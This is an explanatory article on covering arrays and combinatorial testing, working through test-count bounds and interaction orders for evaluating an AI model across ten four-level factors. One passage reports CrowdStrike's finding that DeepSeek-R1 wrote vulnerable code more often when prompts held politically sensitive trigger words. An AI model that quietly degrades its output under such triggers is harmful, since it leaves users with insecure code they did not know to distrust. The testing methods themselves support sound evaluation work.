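# Choosing covering-array strength and test budgets from the estimated interaction order of failures

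## What a covering array is and what it guarantees

Combinatorial testing is a way of choosing tests for a system whose behaviour depends on many conditions at once. It is used because some failures occur only when two or more conditions are combined. Its basic tool is the covering array, a short table of tests that includes every combination of any two conditions, any three, or whatever number the tester chooses. Engineers have used the method on ordinary software since the 1980s. Researchers now also use it to assess language models, according to the survey of the field in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

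For example, *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that receives a food order in Spanish and picks the correct ordering tool, but fills in the tool's fields in English, so the system behind the tool fails. The failure requires both a request in another language and a tool. Without the tool there are no fields to fill in, and with an order in English there is no language mismatch. A tester who tried Spanish conversation without tools, and then tools in English, would see both tests pass.

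Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, found the same pattern in models that answer questions about pictures. One model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred, and again when the question contained the kind of letter confusions that text-scanning software makes. With both changes together, it answered "Brown". For each of 1,500 questions, Wan and Wang ran 40 tests with a single change and 400 with a change to both picture and text. For two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that passed every single-change test failed at least one joint test. But fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on those questions failed, so a few spot checks on any one question would probably have found no failures.

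### Factors, levels and cells

A *factor* is a condition that the tester varies, such as the language of the prompt. A *level* is a value that a factor can take, such as Spanish. The number of factors is k, and the number of levels is v. A *cell* is a choice of one level for every factor. Many different prompts can belong to the same cell, such as the cell for short prompts in Spanish sent to an assistant with a tool.

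A *t-way combination* is a choice of particular levels for t of the factors. "Spanish, with a tool" is a two-way combination, whatever the settings of the other factors. A *covering array* of *strength* t is a set of cells in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, writes it as a table with one row per cell and one column per factor. Whichever t columns one picks, every possible choice of levels for those columns occurs in some row. (Software engineers often say parameter, value and test case where statisticians say factor, level and cell.)

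The smallest useful example has three factors with two levels each. Let the language be English (0) or Spanish (1), the tool off (0) or on (1), and the prompt short (0) or long (1). There are eight cells, and four of them make a covering array of strength 2:

| Cell | Language | Tool | Length | Language and tool | Language and length | Tool and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | English | off | short | 00 | 00 | 00 |
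| 011 | English | on | long | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | Spanish | off | long | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | Spanish | on | short | 11 | 10 | 10 |

The last three columns let you check coverage by hand. Each contains 00, 01, 10 and 11, so every pair of levels appears for every pair of factors. The array needs at least four rows because language and tool alone have four pairs of levels, and each row can hold only one. The food-order failure would show up in the last row if it happens every time its conditions are met.

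For a more realistic case, which will carry the arithmetic from here on, take a company that wants to test an AI assistant on ten factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili |
| Topic | medicine, law, finance, software |
| Prompt length | under 50 words, 50–500, 501–5,000, over 5,000 |
| Tool access | none, web search, code execution, ordering system |
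| User's stated role | none, student, professional, official |
| Turn in the conversation | first, third, tenth, thirtieth |
| Answer format | prose, list, table, code |
| Tone of the user | neutral, friendly, urgent, hostile |
| Attachment | none, image, document, spreadsheet |
| Operator's instructions | none, brief, detailed, restrictive |

Ten factors with four levels each give 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, cells. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the number of t-way combinations for k factors with v levels each as v<sup>t</sup> times the number of ways to pick t factors out of k. Here that is 16 level pairs for each of 45 pairs of factors, or 720 two-way combinations. Each cell contains 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so a small set of cells can include them all.

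### The guarantee

If a failure occurs whenever a particular combination of at most t levels is present, and the tests actually produce every level the array lists, then at least one row of a strength-t covering array must fail.

If the triggering combination has exactly t levels, the array includes it by definition, and the row that contains it fails. If it has fewer, it can be extended to t levels by adding any levels of other factors. The array includes this larger combination, so the row that contains it also contains the trigger and fails. In a strength-3 array for the assistant, "Spanish, with the ordering system" appears with each of the four topics, and each of those rows would expose the failure.

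Testers mostly use the contrapositive of this statement. As Dougherty (2020) points out in *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing*, if every row passes, then no combination of t or fewer levels triggers a failure. Any remaining fault must therefore involve more than t factors. This is a much stronger conclusion than a high pass rate on an arbitrary collection of prompts would support, because it rules out a whole class of failures without requiring the tester to imagine each one.

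A failing row shows that a trigger exists, but generally not which combination it is, as *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (2021) states. A failing row for the ten-factor assistant contains 45 pairs, any of which could be responsible. Finding the right one takes further tests or a different kind of array.

The tester must also be able to recognise a failure, which requires knowing the correct output for each test. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, call this the most glaring difficulty of all. It affects every kind of testing, and a covering array does not help solve it.

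### Three assumptions

The guarantee is mathematical and always holds when its three conditions are met. Whether they are met depends on the tester and the system. Later sections cover each condition.

First, the tester must have listed the right factors and levels. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2012), in *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology*, warn that faults may stay hidden if they involve factors or settings that nobody chose to test. In the version of the food order that Chauhan and colleagues study, the tool normally needs its fields in the user's language, but the model writes them in English. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the tool accepts only English and the model writes in the user's language. The language that the tool expects is therefore a separate factor. It is missing from the list of ten above, and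 a tester who used only one kind of tool would never see the other failure.

A related problem arises with quantities such as prompt length, which the tester has to divide into a few levels. If one level is "over 5,000 words" and a failure begins at 20,000, a test with a 6,000-word prompt covers the level but misses the failure.

A test can also list a level without producing it. Wan and Wang altered their questions with random edits, which sometimes found no word to change in a short question. When they compared the actual inputs, they found that 384,069 of the 661,500 entries nominally given to each model were distinct. An array filled this way can list every required combination even though some never reach the model.

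Second, the trigger must have at most t parts. Covering arrays rest on the premise that most failures need only a few conditions, and *TestifAI* (2026), which applies the idea to deep learning, presents this as an assumption of the method. The four-row array can miss a failure that needs three conditions. If the assistant fails only on long Spanish prompts with the tool on, the failing cell is 111, which is not among the four rows, so all four tests pass.

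The number of factors involved in a failure depends partly on how the tester divides up the conditions. As Wan and Wang write, "The factorization determines the guarantee". Their tests use 20 altered versions of each picture and 20 of each question. If these are treated as two factors with 20 levels each, strength 2 requires all 400 joint tests, which are certain to include the blurred photograph with the garbled question. The same tests can also be described with four factors, namely the type and severity of the change to the picture and the type and severity of the change to the text. A strength-2 array then needs only 25 rows, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Only four of the 16 severity settings for blur with letter confusion produced the wrong answer, so the failure depends on severity as well as on the two types of change. The 25 rows include every pair of levels and can still miss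 it. Testers therefore need to settle which way of counting factors should set the strength before they pick t.

Third, the guarantee assumes that the failure always occurs when its trigger is present. For conventional software this is often reasonable. Kuhn and colleagues give a short code example of a two-way failure in which a faulty instruction runs only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. If the program runs again with the same values, it reaches the same instruction. Dougherty says the standard definition of a covering array assumes this determinism, but considers the assumption often unrealistic where there is noise or randomness.

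A language model can pass a test even when the prompt contains something that makes failure more likely. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words in a prompt made the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such words. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the words could raise the likelihood by 50%, which would bring it to just under 30%. CrowdStrike stressed, in remarks quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that the model would not produce insecure code every time the words were present. A cell that contained the trigger and received one prompt would pass about seven times in ten. A failure in that cell would be weak evidence that the words caused it, because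 almost one answer in five is vulnerable without them.

Some model failures are less erratic. Wan and Wang set their models to choose the likeliest next word at each step, which removes deliberate randomness, and about 90% of the recorded joint failures of the two Qwen models recurred when they re-ran them. Those re-runs used the same picture and question, so a tester who writes a new prompt for the same cell should expect the failure to recur less reliably. When failures are uncertain, a passing array is evidence against a trigger but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many prompts each combination receives.

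### Orthogonal arrays and full factorial experiments

Two older designs are easy to confuse with covering arrays. Both come from the design of experiments, the branch of statistics that R. A. Fisher and others developed in the 1920s to improve agricultural production.

An *orthogonal array* of strength t contains every t-way combination the same number of times, whereas a covering array need only contain each one at least once. The four-row array above is both, since each pair appears exactly once. Kacker and colleagues print a strength-2 covering array that is not orthogonal, with six rows for four two-level factors and one three-level factor. Two two-level factors have four pairs of levels between them, which can appear equally often only if the number of rows is a multiple of four. A two-level and a three-level factor have six pairs, which requires a multiple of six. An orthogonal array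 for these factors therefore needs at least twelve rows.

Equal counts help an experimenter estimate how much a factor changes the failure rate. The experimenter compares the average result at one level with the average at another, and the comparison is fair only if the other factors are mixed in the same proportions at both levels. In the six-row array, the second factor is at level 1 in one of the three rows where the first factor is at level 0, but in two of the three rows where the first factor is at level 1. Part of the second factor's effect would therefore appear to come from the first. A tester who only wants to know whether any pair triggers a failure does not need this balance, which requires extra rows. Engineers began with orthogonal arrays in the 1980s, and Kacker and colleagues credit a 1987 paper by Keizo Tatsumi with the insight that covering each combination once is enough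 in software testing. This assumes a combination that can trigger a failure always does. When it does not, a tester has to estimate rates, and balance becomes more useful.

A *full factorial* experiment runs every cell. Because it includes combinations of every size, the tester doesn't have to guess how many parts a trigger has, but must still list the right factors and deal with uncertain failures. CrowdStrike's study was a full factorial that crossed 50 coding tasks with 121 settings of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 tests. A strength-2 array would not have reduced the number of tests, because with only two factors it is the same as the full factorial.

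The assistant's ten factors, with four levels each, give 1,048,576 cells. A well-funded developer could run a million tests, and Wan and Wang collected 2.6 million responses from four models. But one prompt per cell would allow no repeats, and the developer would have to run every test again for each new version of the model. Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests are enough to include every three-way combination for ten four-level factors.

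## How the number of tests grows

A tester choosing between strengths 2, 3 and 4 needs to know how many tests each would require. The usual rule is that the number of tests grows in proportion to v<sup>t</sup> × log k, so adding factors adds few tests, while adding levels or raising the strength adds many. The rule comes from two short proofs, one that every covering array needs at least v<sup>t</sup> tests and one that a certain larger number is always enough. Mathematicians call the smallest possible number of tests the *covering array number*, and in most cases they know only a range for it.

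### The lower bound

Any t factors with v levels each have v<sup>t</sup> combinations of levels, and each row contains exactly one of these. An array of strength t therefore needs at least v<sup>t</sup> rows. For the assistant with ten four-level factors, this lower bound is 16 rows at strength 2, 64 at strength 3, 256 at strength 4 and 1,024 at strength 5.

An inequality in Colbourn's survey raises these figures. In a strength-3 array for the assistant, the Spanish rows must contain every pair of levels of the other nine factors, because the full array includes each such pair together with Spanish. The Spanish rows therefore form a strength-2 array for nine factors. The same holds for the other three languages, so the full array is at least four times as long as the shortest strength-2 array for those factors. In general, raising the strength by one and adding one factor multiplies the minimum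 number of rows by at least v.

*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists 21 rows as the exact minimum for seven four-level factors at strength 2. An array with more factors needs at least as many rows, because deleting columns from a covering array leaves a covering array. The assistant therefore needs at least 21 rows at strength 2, 84 at strength 3, 336 at strength 4 and 1,344 at strength 5.

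### The upper bound from random rows

Suppose that a tester fills in each row by picking every level at random, with equal chances. A given three-way combination, such as "Spanish, medicine, with the ordering system", appears in a row with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. The chance that N rows all miss it is (63/64)<sup>N</sup>. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten factors and 64 combinations of levels for each, which makes 7,680 combinations in all. The average number that N random rows miss is therefore 7,680 × (63/64)<sup>N</sup>. The general formula is

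expected number of missed combinations = C(k, t) × v<sup>t</sup> × (1 − v<sup>−t</sup>)<sup>N</sup>,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to pick t factors out of k.

For the assistant at strength 3, 100 random rows miss about 1,590 combinations on average, 300 rows miss about 68, and 500 rows miss about three. At 569 rows the average falls just below 1. Because an array can only miss a whole number of combinations, at least one array with 569 rows must miss none and so be a covering array, although a particular random draw may still miss some. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016) give this proof in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* and trace the bound to Stein, Lovász and Johnson.

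Setting the formula equal to 1 and solving for N gives

N = (ln C(k, t) + t ln v) / −ln(1 − v<sup>−t</sup>).

The denominator is very close to 1/v<sup>t</sup>, so N is roughly v<sup>t</sup> × (ln C(k, t) + t ln v). Since C(k, t) is at most k<sup>t</sup>, N is no more than about t × v<sup>t</sup> × ln(kv). For a fixed strength and number of levels, N grows with the logarithm of k.

The logarithm appears because each random row removes, on average, the same fraction of the combinations that are still missing. At strength 3 with four levels, that fraction is 1/64. If extra factors make the list of combinations ten times as long, the tester needs only about 146 more rows, enough to shrink the list tenfold. Raising the strength to 4 lowers the fraction to 1/256, so the same reduction takes four times as many rows.

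The next table shows how many rows the random-row formula requires when either the number of factors or the number of levels doubles.

| Strength | 10 factors, 4 levels | 20 factors, 4 levels | 10 factors, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 125 | 506 |
| 3 | 569 | 712 | 5,640 |
| 4 | 2,783 | 3,585 | 55,965 |
| 5 | 12,754 | 16,970 | about 522,000 |

Doubling the number of factors increases the number of tests by between 23% and 33%. Doubling the number of levels multiplies it by about 5 at strength 2 and by about 41 at strength 5. A tester who is unsure whether the user's tone matters can therefore include it with few extra tests, but should think harder before splitting each factor into eight levels instead of four.

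A construction in Colbourn's survey shows logarithmic growth without using probability. For example, a strength-2 array with 24 rows for ten four-level factors can be extended to 100 factors, labeled with pairs (i, j) of numbers from 1 to 10. In the first 24 rows of the new array, factor (i, j) has the entries of column i of the small array. In the next 24 rows, it has the entries of column j. Any two factors differ in their first or second number, so at least one half of the new array contains every pair of their levels. Doubling the number of tests from 24 to 48 therefore squares the number of factors covered, from 10 to 100.

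### Where the rule is loose

The random-row bound always holds, but it can be several times too high. The clearest case is strength 2 with two levels, where mathematicians have had an exact formula since the early 1970s. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, restate it: N tests are enough for k factors if k is at most C(N − 1, N/2), with N/2 rounded up. Six tests therefore suffice for ten factors, where the random-row formula asks for 19. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, describe a construction that produces these six tests:

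| Test | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first test sets every factor to level 0, which gives each pair of factors the combination 0,0. Each factor is at level 1 in three of the last five tests, and no two factors have the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so for any two factors, some test has both at level 1. Because the two groups are different but equal in size, each contains a test that the other lacks, which gives the combinations 1,0 and 0,1. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so the method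 can handle at most ten factors. A seventh test raises the limit to 15 factors, and ten tests are enough for 126.

Serra and colleagues point out that when the number of tests is even, columns that are half zeros and half ones cover all pairs, provided that no two columns are identical or exact opposites. Random columns are often unbalanced or too similar to one another, so they need extra tests to cover all pairs.

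With more than two levels, the exact minimum at strength 2 is generally unknown, but its long-run growth is known. Gargano, Körner and Vaccaro proved in the early 1990s that for very large k it approaches (v/2) × log<sub>2</sub> k. With four levels, doubling the number of factors then adds about two tests, whereas the random-row formula adds more than 20. The result is also proportional to the number of levels, not its square. But this formula is no use for the assistant, because for ten factors it gives 6.6 tests, below the minimum of 16, and it exceeds 16 only beyond 256 factors.

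For strengths above 2, the number of tests grows with log k, but nobody has established the factor that multiplies log k or exactly how that factor depends on v and t. *A Semi-Random Construction of Small Covering Arrays* (Das and Mészáros, 2017) gives a lower bound of about ½ × v<sup>t−1</sup> × log<sub>2</sub> k for large k, while the upper bounds contain v<sup>t</sup>.

Several results have narrowed this gap. For strength 3 and four levels, the basic random-row argument allows up to 132 extra rows each time the number of factors doubles, once there are very many factors. Godbole, Skipper and Sunley reduced this to 88 in 1996 by using the fact that a random array misses two combinations independently when they share no factor. Sarkar and Colbourn reduced it to 80 by drawing rows at random and relabeling the levels of each in twelve ways, so that the resulting family of rows covers a whole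 group of related combinations. Das and Mészáros reduced it to 69. The lower bound is only 8, so the true figure could still be far smaller.

A second improvement by Sarkar and Colbourn is more useful for small numbers of factors. Random rows cover most combinations quickly, but covering the last few takes many more rows. For the assistant at strength 3, 304 random rows leave an average of just under 64 of the 7,680 combinations uncovered, so some array of that length misses at most 63. Adding one row for each missing combination gives a complete array with 367 rows instead of 569. In general, this two-stage method needs about v<sup>t</sup> × (ln C(k, t) + 1) rows.

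Das and Mészáros build the array from more structured blocks of rows. At strength 3 with four levels, covering every combination for even one group of three factors takes at least 64 rows. They show that 64 well-chosen rows can cover at least 88 of the assistant's 120 groups. If a tester stacks four such blocks and shuffles the factors at random in each, fewer than one group remains incomplete on average. Some shuffle must therefore leave no group incomplete, so a covering array with 256 rows exists. This argument requires v, the number of levels, to be a prime or a power of a prime, such as 4, 5, 7 or 8.

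Work from 2025 and 2026 has settled some individual cases but has not changed what is known in general. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved that 18 tests are the minimum for 17 to 20 two-level factors at strength 3. Arrays of that size had been in print since 1993, but ruling out 17 tests took a computer search of almost 512 days. The inequality described above then gave a fifth exact value, 36 tests for 18 factors at strength 4, because it requires at least twice 18 tests and an array with 36 already existed. In January 2026, *A Remark on Downlink Massive Random Access* (2026) still described the exact size as an open problem in general, except for pairs of two-level factors. A month later, *An improved Lower Bound for Local Failover in Directed Networks* (2026) used essentially the same lower bound for general strengths as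 Das and Mészáros.

### The best published sizes for the assistant

Researchers searching case by case have found much smaller arrays than the general bounds guarantee. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) tabulates the best known size ranges for up to ten factors. Sarkar's doctoral thesis on covering arrays (2016) uses ten factors with four levels as an example and quotes smaller sizes for strengths 3 and 6. In the table below, the sizes for strengths 4 and 5 are from the 2010 paper.

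| Strength | Combinations to include | v<sup>t</sup> | Best lower bound | Smallest published array | Two-stage bound | Random-row bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 74 | 102 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 84 | 100 | 367 | 569 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 336 | 508 | 1,622 | 2,783 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 1,024 | 1,344 | 2,044 | 6,683 | 12,754 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 4,096 | 4,864 | 8,176 | 25,995 | 55,965 |

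The published arrays have about a seventh to a quarter as many rows as the random-row bound. They are also fairly close to the smallest possible, which could have at most three fewer tests at strength 2 and at most 16 fewer at strength 3. For planning, testing the assistant takes about one and a half times v<sup>t</sup> tests at strengths 2 and 3, and about twice v<sup>t</sup> at strengths 4 to 6. Each extra unit of strength multiplies the number of tests by four or five. A team that can run 600 different cells can reach strength 4, but strength 5 would take more than three times that many.

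Actual array sizes rise less smoothly than the formulas suggest. With two levels and strength 3, Lawrence and colleagues report that the minimum is 12 tests for any number of factors from 6 to 11, and 15 for 12 factors. Sizes also grow unevenly with the number of levels. For ten factors at strength 3, the 2010 tables list 185 tests with five levels, 393 with six, 479 with seven and 512 with eight. The array with eight levels has 8<sup>3</sup> tests, the fewest possible, so it is orthogonal: for any three factors, every combination of levels appears exactly once. Many of the most efficient constructions are unavailable for six levels because six is not a power of a prime.

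### How to build an array

*A Remark on Downlink Massive Random Access* divides the methods into mathematical constructions, computer searches and mixtures of the two. Constructions are fast and work for very large arrays, but only for certain numbers of factors and levels. Searches can handle almost any case, but they slow down as the strength rises.

The best-known construction uses polynomials. Each row represents a polynomial of degree less than t, and each column represents a point at which to evaluate it, using arithmetic with only v numbers (a finite field). The values at any t points determine the polynomial, so every combination of levels in any t columns occurs in exactly one row. This gives v<sup>t</sup> rows, the minimum, but the basic version handles at most v + 1 factors. With four levels, it covers all pairs for five factors in 16 tests, half as many as in the assistant's list.

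Another construction in Colbourn's survey does reach ten factors. It starts with a string of ten symbols. The tester rotates the string through all ten positions, makes three versions of each rotation by cycling three of the four levels, and adds one row in which every entry is the fourth level. This gives 31 tests at strength 2, seven more than the best known array, but anyone can generate them in moments.

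A common type of search builds the array one row at a time, each time looking for a row that covers as many of the missing combinations as possible. Serra and colleagues list AETG and PICT, which both work this way, among the popular tools. Sarkar and Colbourn analyse a version called the density algorithm, which always finds a row that covers at least as many missing combinations as a random row would on average. By their estimate, this guarantees an array of roughly 305 rows for the assistant at strength 3. In practice the algorithm often does much better, and it has produced many of the smallest known arrays. However, it needs a lot of memory because it has to keep track of every combination, and there are 18.8 billion of them for 54 three-level factors at strength 6.

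In that large case, random rows were competitive. The best array known when Sarkar and Colbourn wrote had 17,197 rows. Their two-stage argument showed that 13,162 were enough, with the first 12,402 chosen at random and each remaining row covering one combination still missing. Published arrays therefore have the greatest advantage over random ones for small problems like the assistant, where researchers have searched hardest.

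Other programs add one factor at a time. They start with all combinations of the first t factors, append a column for the next factor, and fill it in to cover as many new combinations as possible. They then add rows for any combinations still missing before moving on to the next factor. NIST has used one such program, IPOG-F, to generate a large library of arrays. *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* reports that the refinements it introduced in IPOG-F made the method more than five times faster in nearly all cases and the arrays about 5% smaller.

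Simulated annealing starts from a complete table with a fixed number of rows and changes entries at random, keeping changes that reduce the number of missing combinations. Early on it also accepts some changes for the worse, which helps it move on from tables that no single change would improve. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues used this method to find 24 tests for twelve four-level factors at strength 2, where the previous record was 26. Deleting any two columns gives a 24-test array for the assistant. Annealing produces some of the smallest arrays, but each one can take a long time to compute.

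General-purpose tools usually produce somewhat larger arrays in exchange for speed. Kuhn and colleagues report 151 tests for the assistant at strength 3, about 50% more than the best known 100. The gap is smaller for ten six-level factors at strength 4, where NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,713 tests, 13% more than the 3,287 in the 2010 tables. The extra tests take time and money, but they repeat some combinations, which helps when failures are uncertain.

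Finding the smallest arrays has recently become harder. For many years Charles Colbourn maintained tables of the best known sizes for strengths 2 to 6 and up to 25 levels. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that they went offline in 2025 after Colbourn retired and the university redesigned its website. Copies survive in the Internet Archive and in Grömping's online repository. The tables give only each array's size and a brief hint at its construction, so a tester who learns that 24 tests are enough still has to construct them. Grömping's free R package, CAs, implements many of the constructions.

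## Which meaning of interaction order sets the strength

To choose a strength, a tester needs to know how many factors interact in the failures that matter. Software engineers count the conditions that a failure needs, while statisticians fit a model of failure rates and take the size of the largest group of factors with a joint effect. Either count can be larger, and only the engineers' count determines which strength to use.

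### Trigger order

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) defines the failure-triggering fault interaction (FTFI) number as the number of conditions that a failure requires. In the paper's example, a microwave oven fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, so the failure has an FTFI number of 2.

A more general term is *trigger order*, written s. A set of levels is a trigger if every cell that contains it fails. The trigger order of a failure is the number of levels in the smallest trigger that the failing cell contains.

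The guarantee for covering arrays holds only if the strength is at least s. Suppose the assistant fails exactly when a prompt is in Spanish, concerns medicine and comes with the ordering system. Of the 1,048,576 cells, 16,384 contain all three levels. A tester who ran only the other 1,032,192 would see no failure. Those tests would still cover every pair of levels, because a pair can fix at most two of the three trigger factors and the remaining one can take a different level. The same argument works for any trigger with more than t levels. To be sure of catching a group of failures, the strength must be at least the largest trigger order among them.

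A weaker array can still find the failure by chance. Each row contains 120 three-way combinations, so the assistant's 24-row array of strength 2 covers at most 2,880 of the 7,680 possible combinations, or 37.5%.

### Statistical interaction order

In a factorial experiment, the analyst describes the failure rate as a sum of terms. With three conditions x, y and z, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, the model is

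rate = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x + b<sub>2</sub>y + b<sub>3</sub>z + b<sub>12</sub>xy + b<sub>13</sub>xz + b<sub>23</sub>yz + b<sub>123</sub>xyz.

The coefficient b<sub>12</sub> measures how far the rate with both x and y differs from the rate expected from adding their separate effects. The *statistical interaction order* is the number of factors in the largest group with a non-zero joint term.

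*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes terms of this kind for 50 open language models. The conditions are the words of a question, each either shown to the model or masked. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the meaning "beginner", so the pair has its own term.

They measured the model's output in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The choice of scale can change the statistical order. Suppose an assistant fails 1% of the time, and each of two conditions multiplies the odds of failure by ten. The failure rate is then 9.2% with either condition alone and 50.3% with both. On the log-odds scale the effects add up, so the order is 1. On the scale of rates they would add up to only 17.3%, so a statistical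 model needs a two-way term and the order is 2. The trigger order is the same on either scale. If a failure rate above 30% counts as a failure, the trigger requires both conditions, so its order is 2.

### Worked cases

The next table compares the two orders for four simple rules, under which a cell either always fails or never does.

| The system fails when | Failure rate | Statistical order | Trigger order |
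|---|---|---|---|
| any condition is present | x + y + z − xy − xz − yz + xyz | 3 | 1 |
| all three conditions agree | 1 − x − y − z + xy + yz + xz | 2 | 3 |
| all three conditions are present | xyz | 3 | 3 |
| an odd number of conditions are present | x + y + z − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz | 3 | 3 |

Under the "any condition" rule, the assistant might fail if the prompt is in Spanish, the user is hostile, or there is an attachment, so a single level is enough to cause a failure. The higher terms only correct for double counting. When two conditions are present, x + y gives a failure rate of 200%, and −xy brings it back to 100%. Two tests, 000 and 111, include every level, and 111 fails. A tester who took the strength from the three-way term would run 100 tests on the ten-factor assistant, although four are enough to include every level of every factor.

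The "all agree" rule leads to the opposite mistake, which is more serious because the tester can miss the failure. Its triggers are 000 and 111, and each needs all three levels, since changing any one of them makes the system pass. In the formula, the three-way term from 111 cancels the one from 000, so only single and paired terms remain. A tester who chose strength 2 for this reason might run the rows 001, 010, 100, 011, 101 and 110, which include every pair of levels but all pass. A four-row array would find the failure, because only two such arrays of strength 2 exist for three two-level factors and each happens to contain either 000 or 111. But only strength 3, which here means testing all eight cells, guarantees a failing row.

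The last two rules both require strength 3, but they differ in what a smaller experiment would reveal. If the system fails only when all three conditions are present, one cell in eight fails overall, one in four among those with x, and one in two among those with both x and y, so each factor is associated with failure even on its own. Under the "odd number" rule, known as parity, half of all cells fail, and the proportion is the same at either level of any one factor and at any combination of levels of two factors. Failure rates averaged over one or two factors therefore show no sign of the rule.

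The table's formulas don't show these traces. In them, the rule "all three are present" has a single term and parity has terms of every order. Coding the levels as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 makes each term a comparison of averages. The first rule becomes (1 + x + y + z + xy + xz + yz + xyz)/8 and parity becomes (1 + xyz)/2. Changing the coding never changes the highest order, but it can create or remove lower-order terms, so a report that a factor has "no effect on its own" needs to state the coding.

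Two-factor parity is easy to imagine in practice. If a model always fills in a tool's fields in the user's language, and the tool expects either English or Spanish, the order fails whenever the two languages differ. Half of the English orders and half of the Spanish ones fail, so the user's language appears not to matter. A tester who combined only the factors with visible effects would drop both languages.

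### How far apart the two orders can be

The statistical order can exceed the trigger order by any amount. For example, a system that fails if any of ten conditions is present has a ten-way interaction term but a trigger order of 1.

Mathematicians have studied the opposite gap under other names. The degree of a yes-or-no rule is its statistical order. *An Optimal Separation Between Certificate Complexity and Approximate Degree* (Balodis, 2026) defines the rule's *certificate complexity* as the number of levels one must fix to force the outcome of the hardest cell. When only failing cells are considered, this number is the largest trigger order.

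*Variations on the Sensitivity Conjecture* (Hatami, Kulkarni and Pankratov, 2010) describes a rule found by Kushilevitz that has six conditions and no term above three-way. If its zeros stand for failures, the cell with no conditions present fails, and adding any single condition makes it pass, so that failure has a trigger order of 6. A strength-3 array might miss it even while finding other failures in the same system. Nesting the rule inside itself gives a rule with 36 conditions, no term above nine-way, and a cell whose outcome depends on all 36 conditions.

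Pabbaraju (2026) proved in *Optimal Unambiguous DNFs and Alon-Saks-Seymour* that certificate complexity can grow as fast as the square of the degree. Earlier work had shown that it cannot grow much faster than the cube. Pabbaraju and Balodis separately showed that the number of levels can grow even faster, as about the fourth power of the model's order, if the model's predictions may be off by up to a third in each cell. The rules in these proofs are mathematical constructions, and a real assistant may have nothing like them, but they show that no general formula can turn a statistical order into a strength.

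The statistical order is safe to use as the strength if adding a condition never prevents a failure, a property called monotonicity. If a smallest trigger has s conditions and every other condition is absent, the system fails only when all s are present. The model must then contain an s-way term, so the statistical order is at least s. A tester who uses it as the strength may run too many tests but will not miss the trigger. The "all agree" rule is not monotone, because adding one condition to 000 stops the failure.

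Monotone rules are also easier to explore. According to *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020), their certificate complexity equals the largest number of single changes to any one cell that would each reverse its outcome. A tester can therefore learn about trigger orders by changing one condition at a time. But a language model's failures may not follow a monotone rule. For example, detailed operator instructions might well prevent a failure that Spanish and a tool would otherwise cause.

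### Finding trigger orders from a model or from failing cells

The reliable way to get a trigger order is to search for the triggers themselves:

1. Choose a threshold, the failure rate at which a cell counts as failing.
2. Give each cell a rate, either measured or predicted by the fitted model.
3. For each failing cell, check its single levels, then its pairs, then its triples, and so on. Stop at the first set whose rate stays at or above the threshold in every cell that contains it.
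4. Use the largest set size found in this way as the strength.

The third step checks every cell because a high average is not enough. Under the rule "all three conditions are present", cells with x and y fail half the time on average, but an array may include that pair in only one row, where z may be absent. For the assistant, this means checking at most 40 single levels, 720 pairs and 7,680 triples against the model's predictions before moving on to larger sets.

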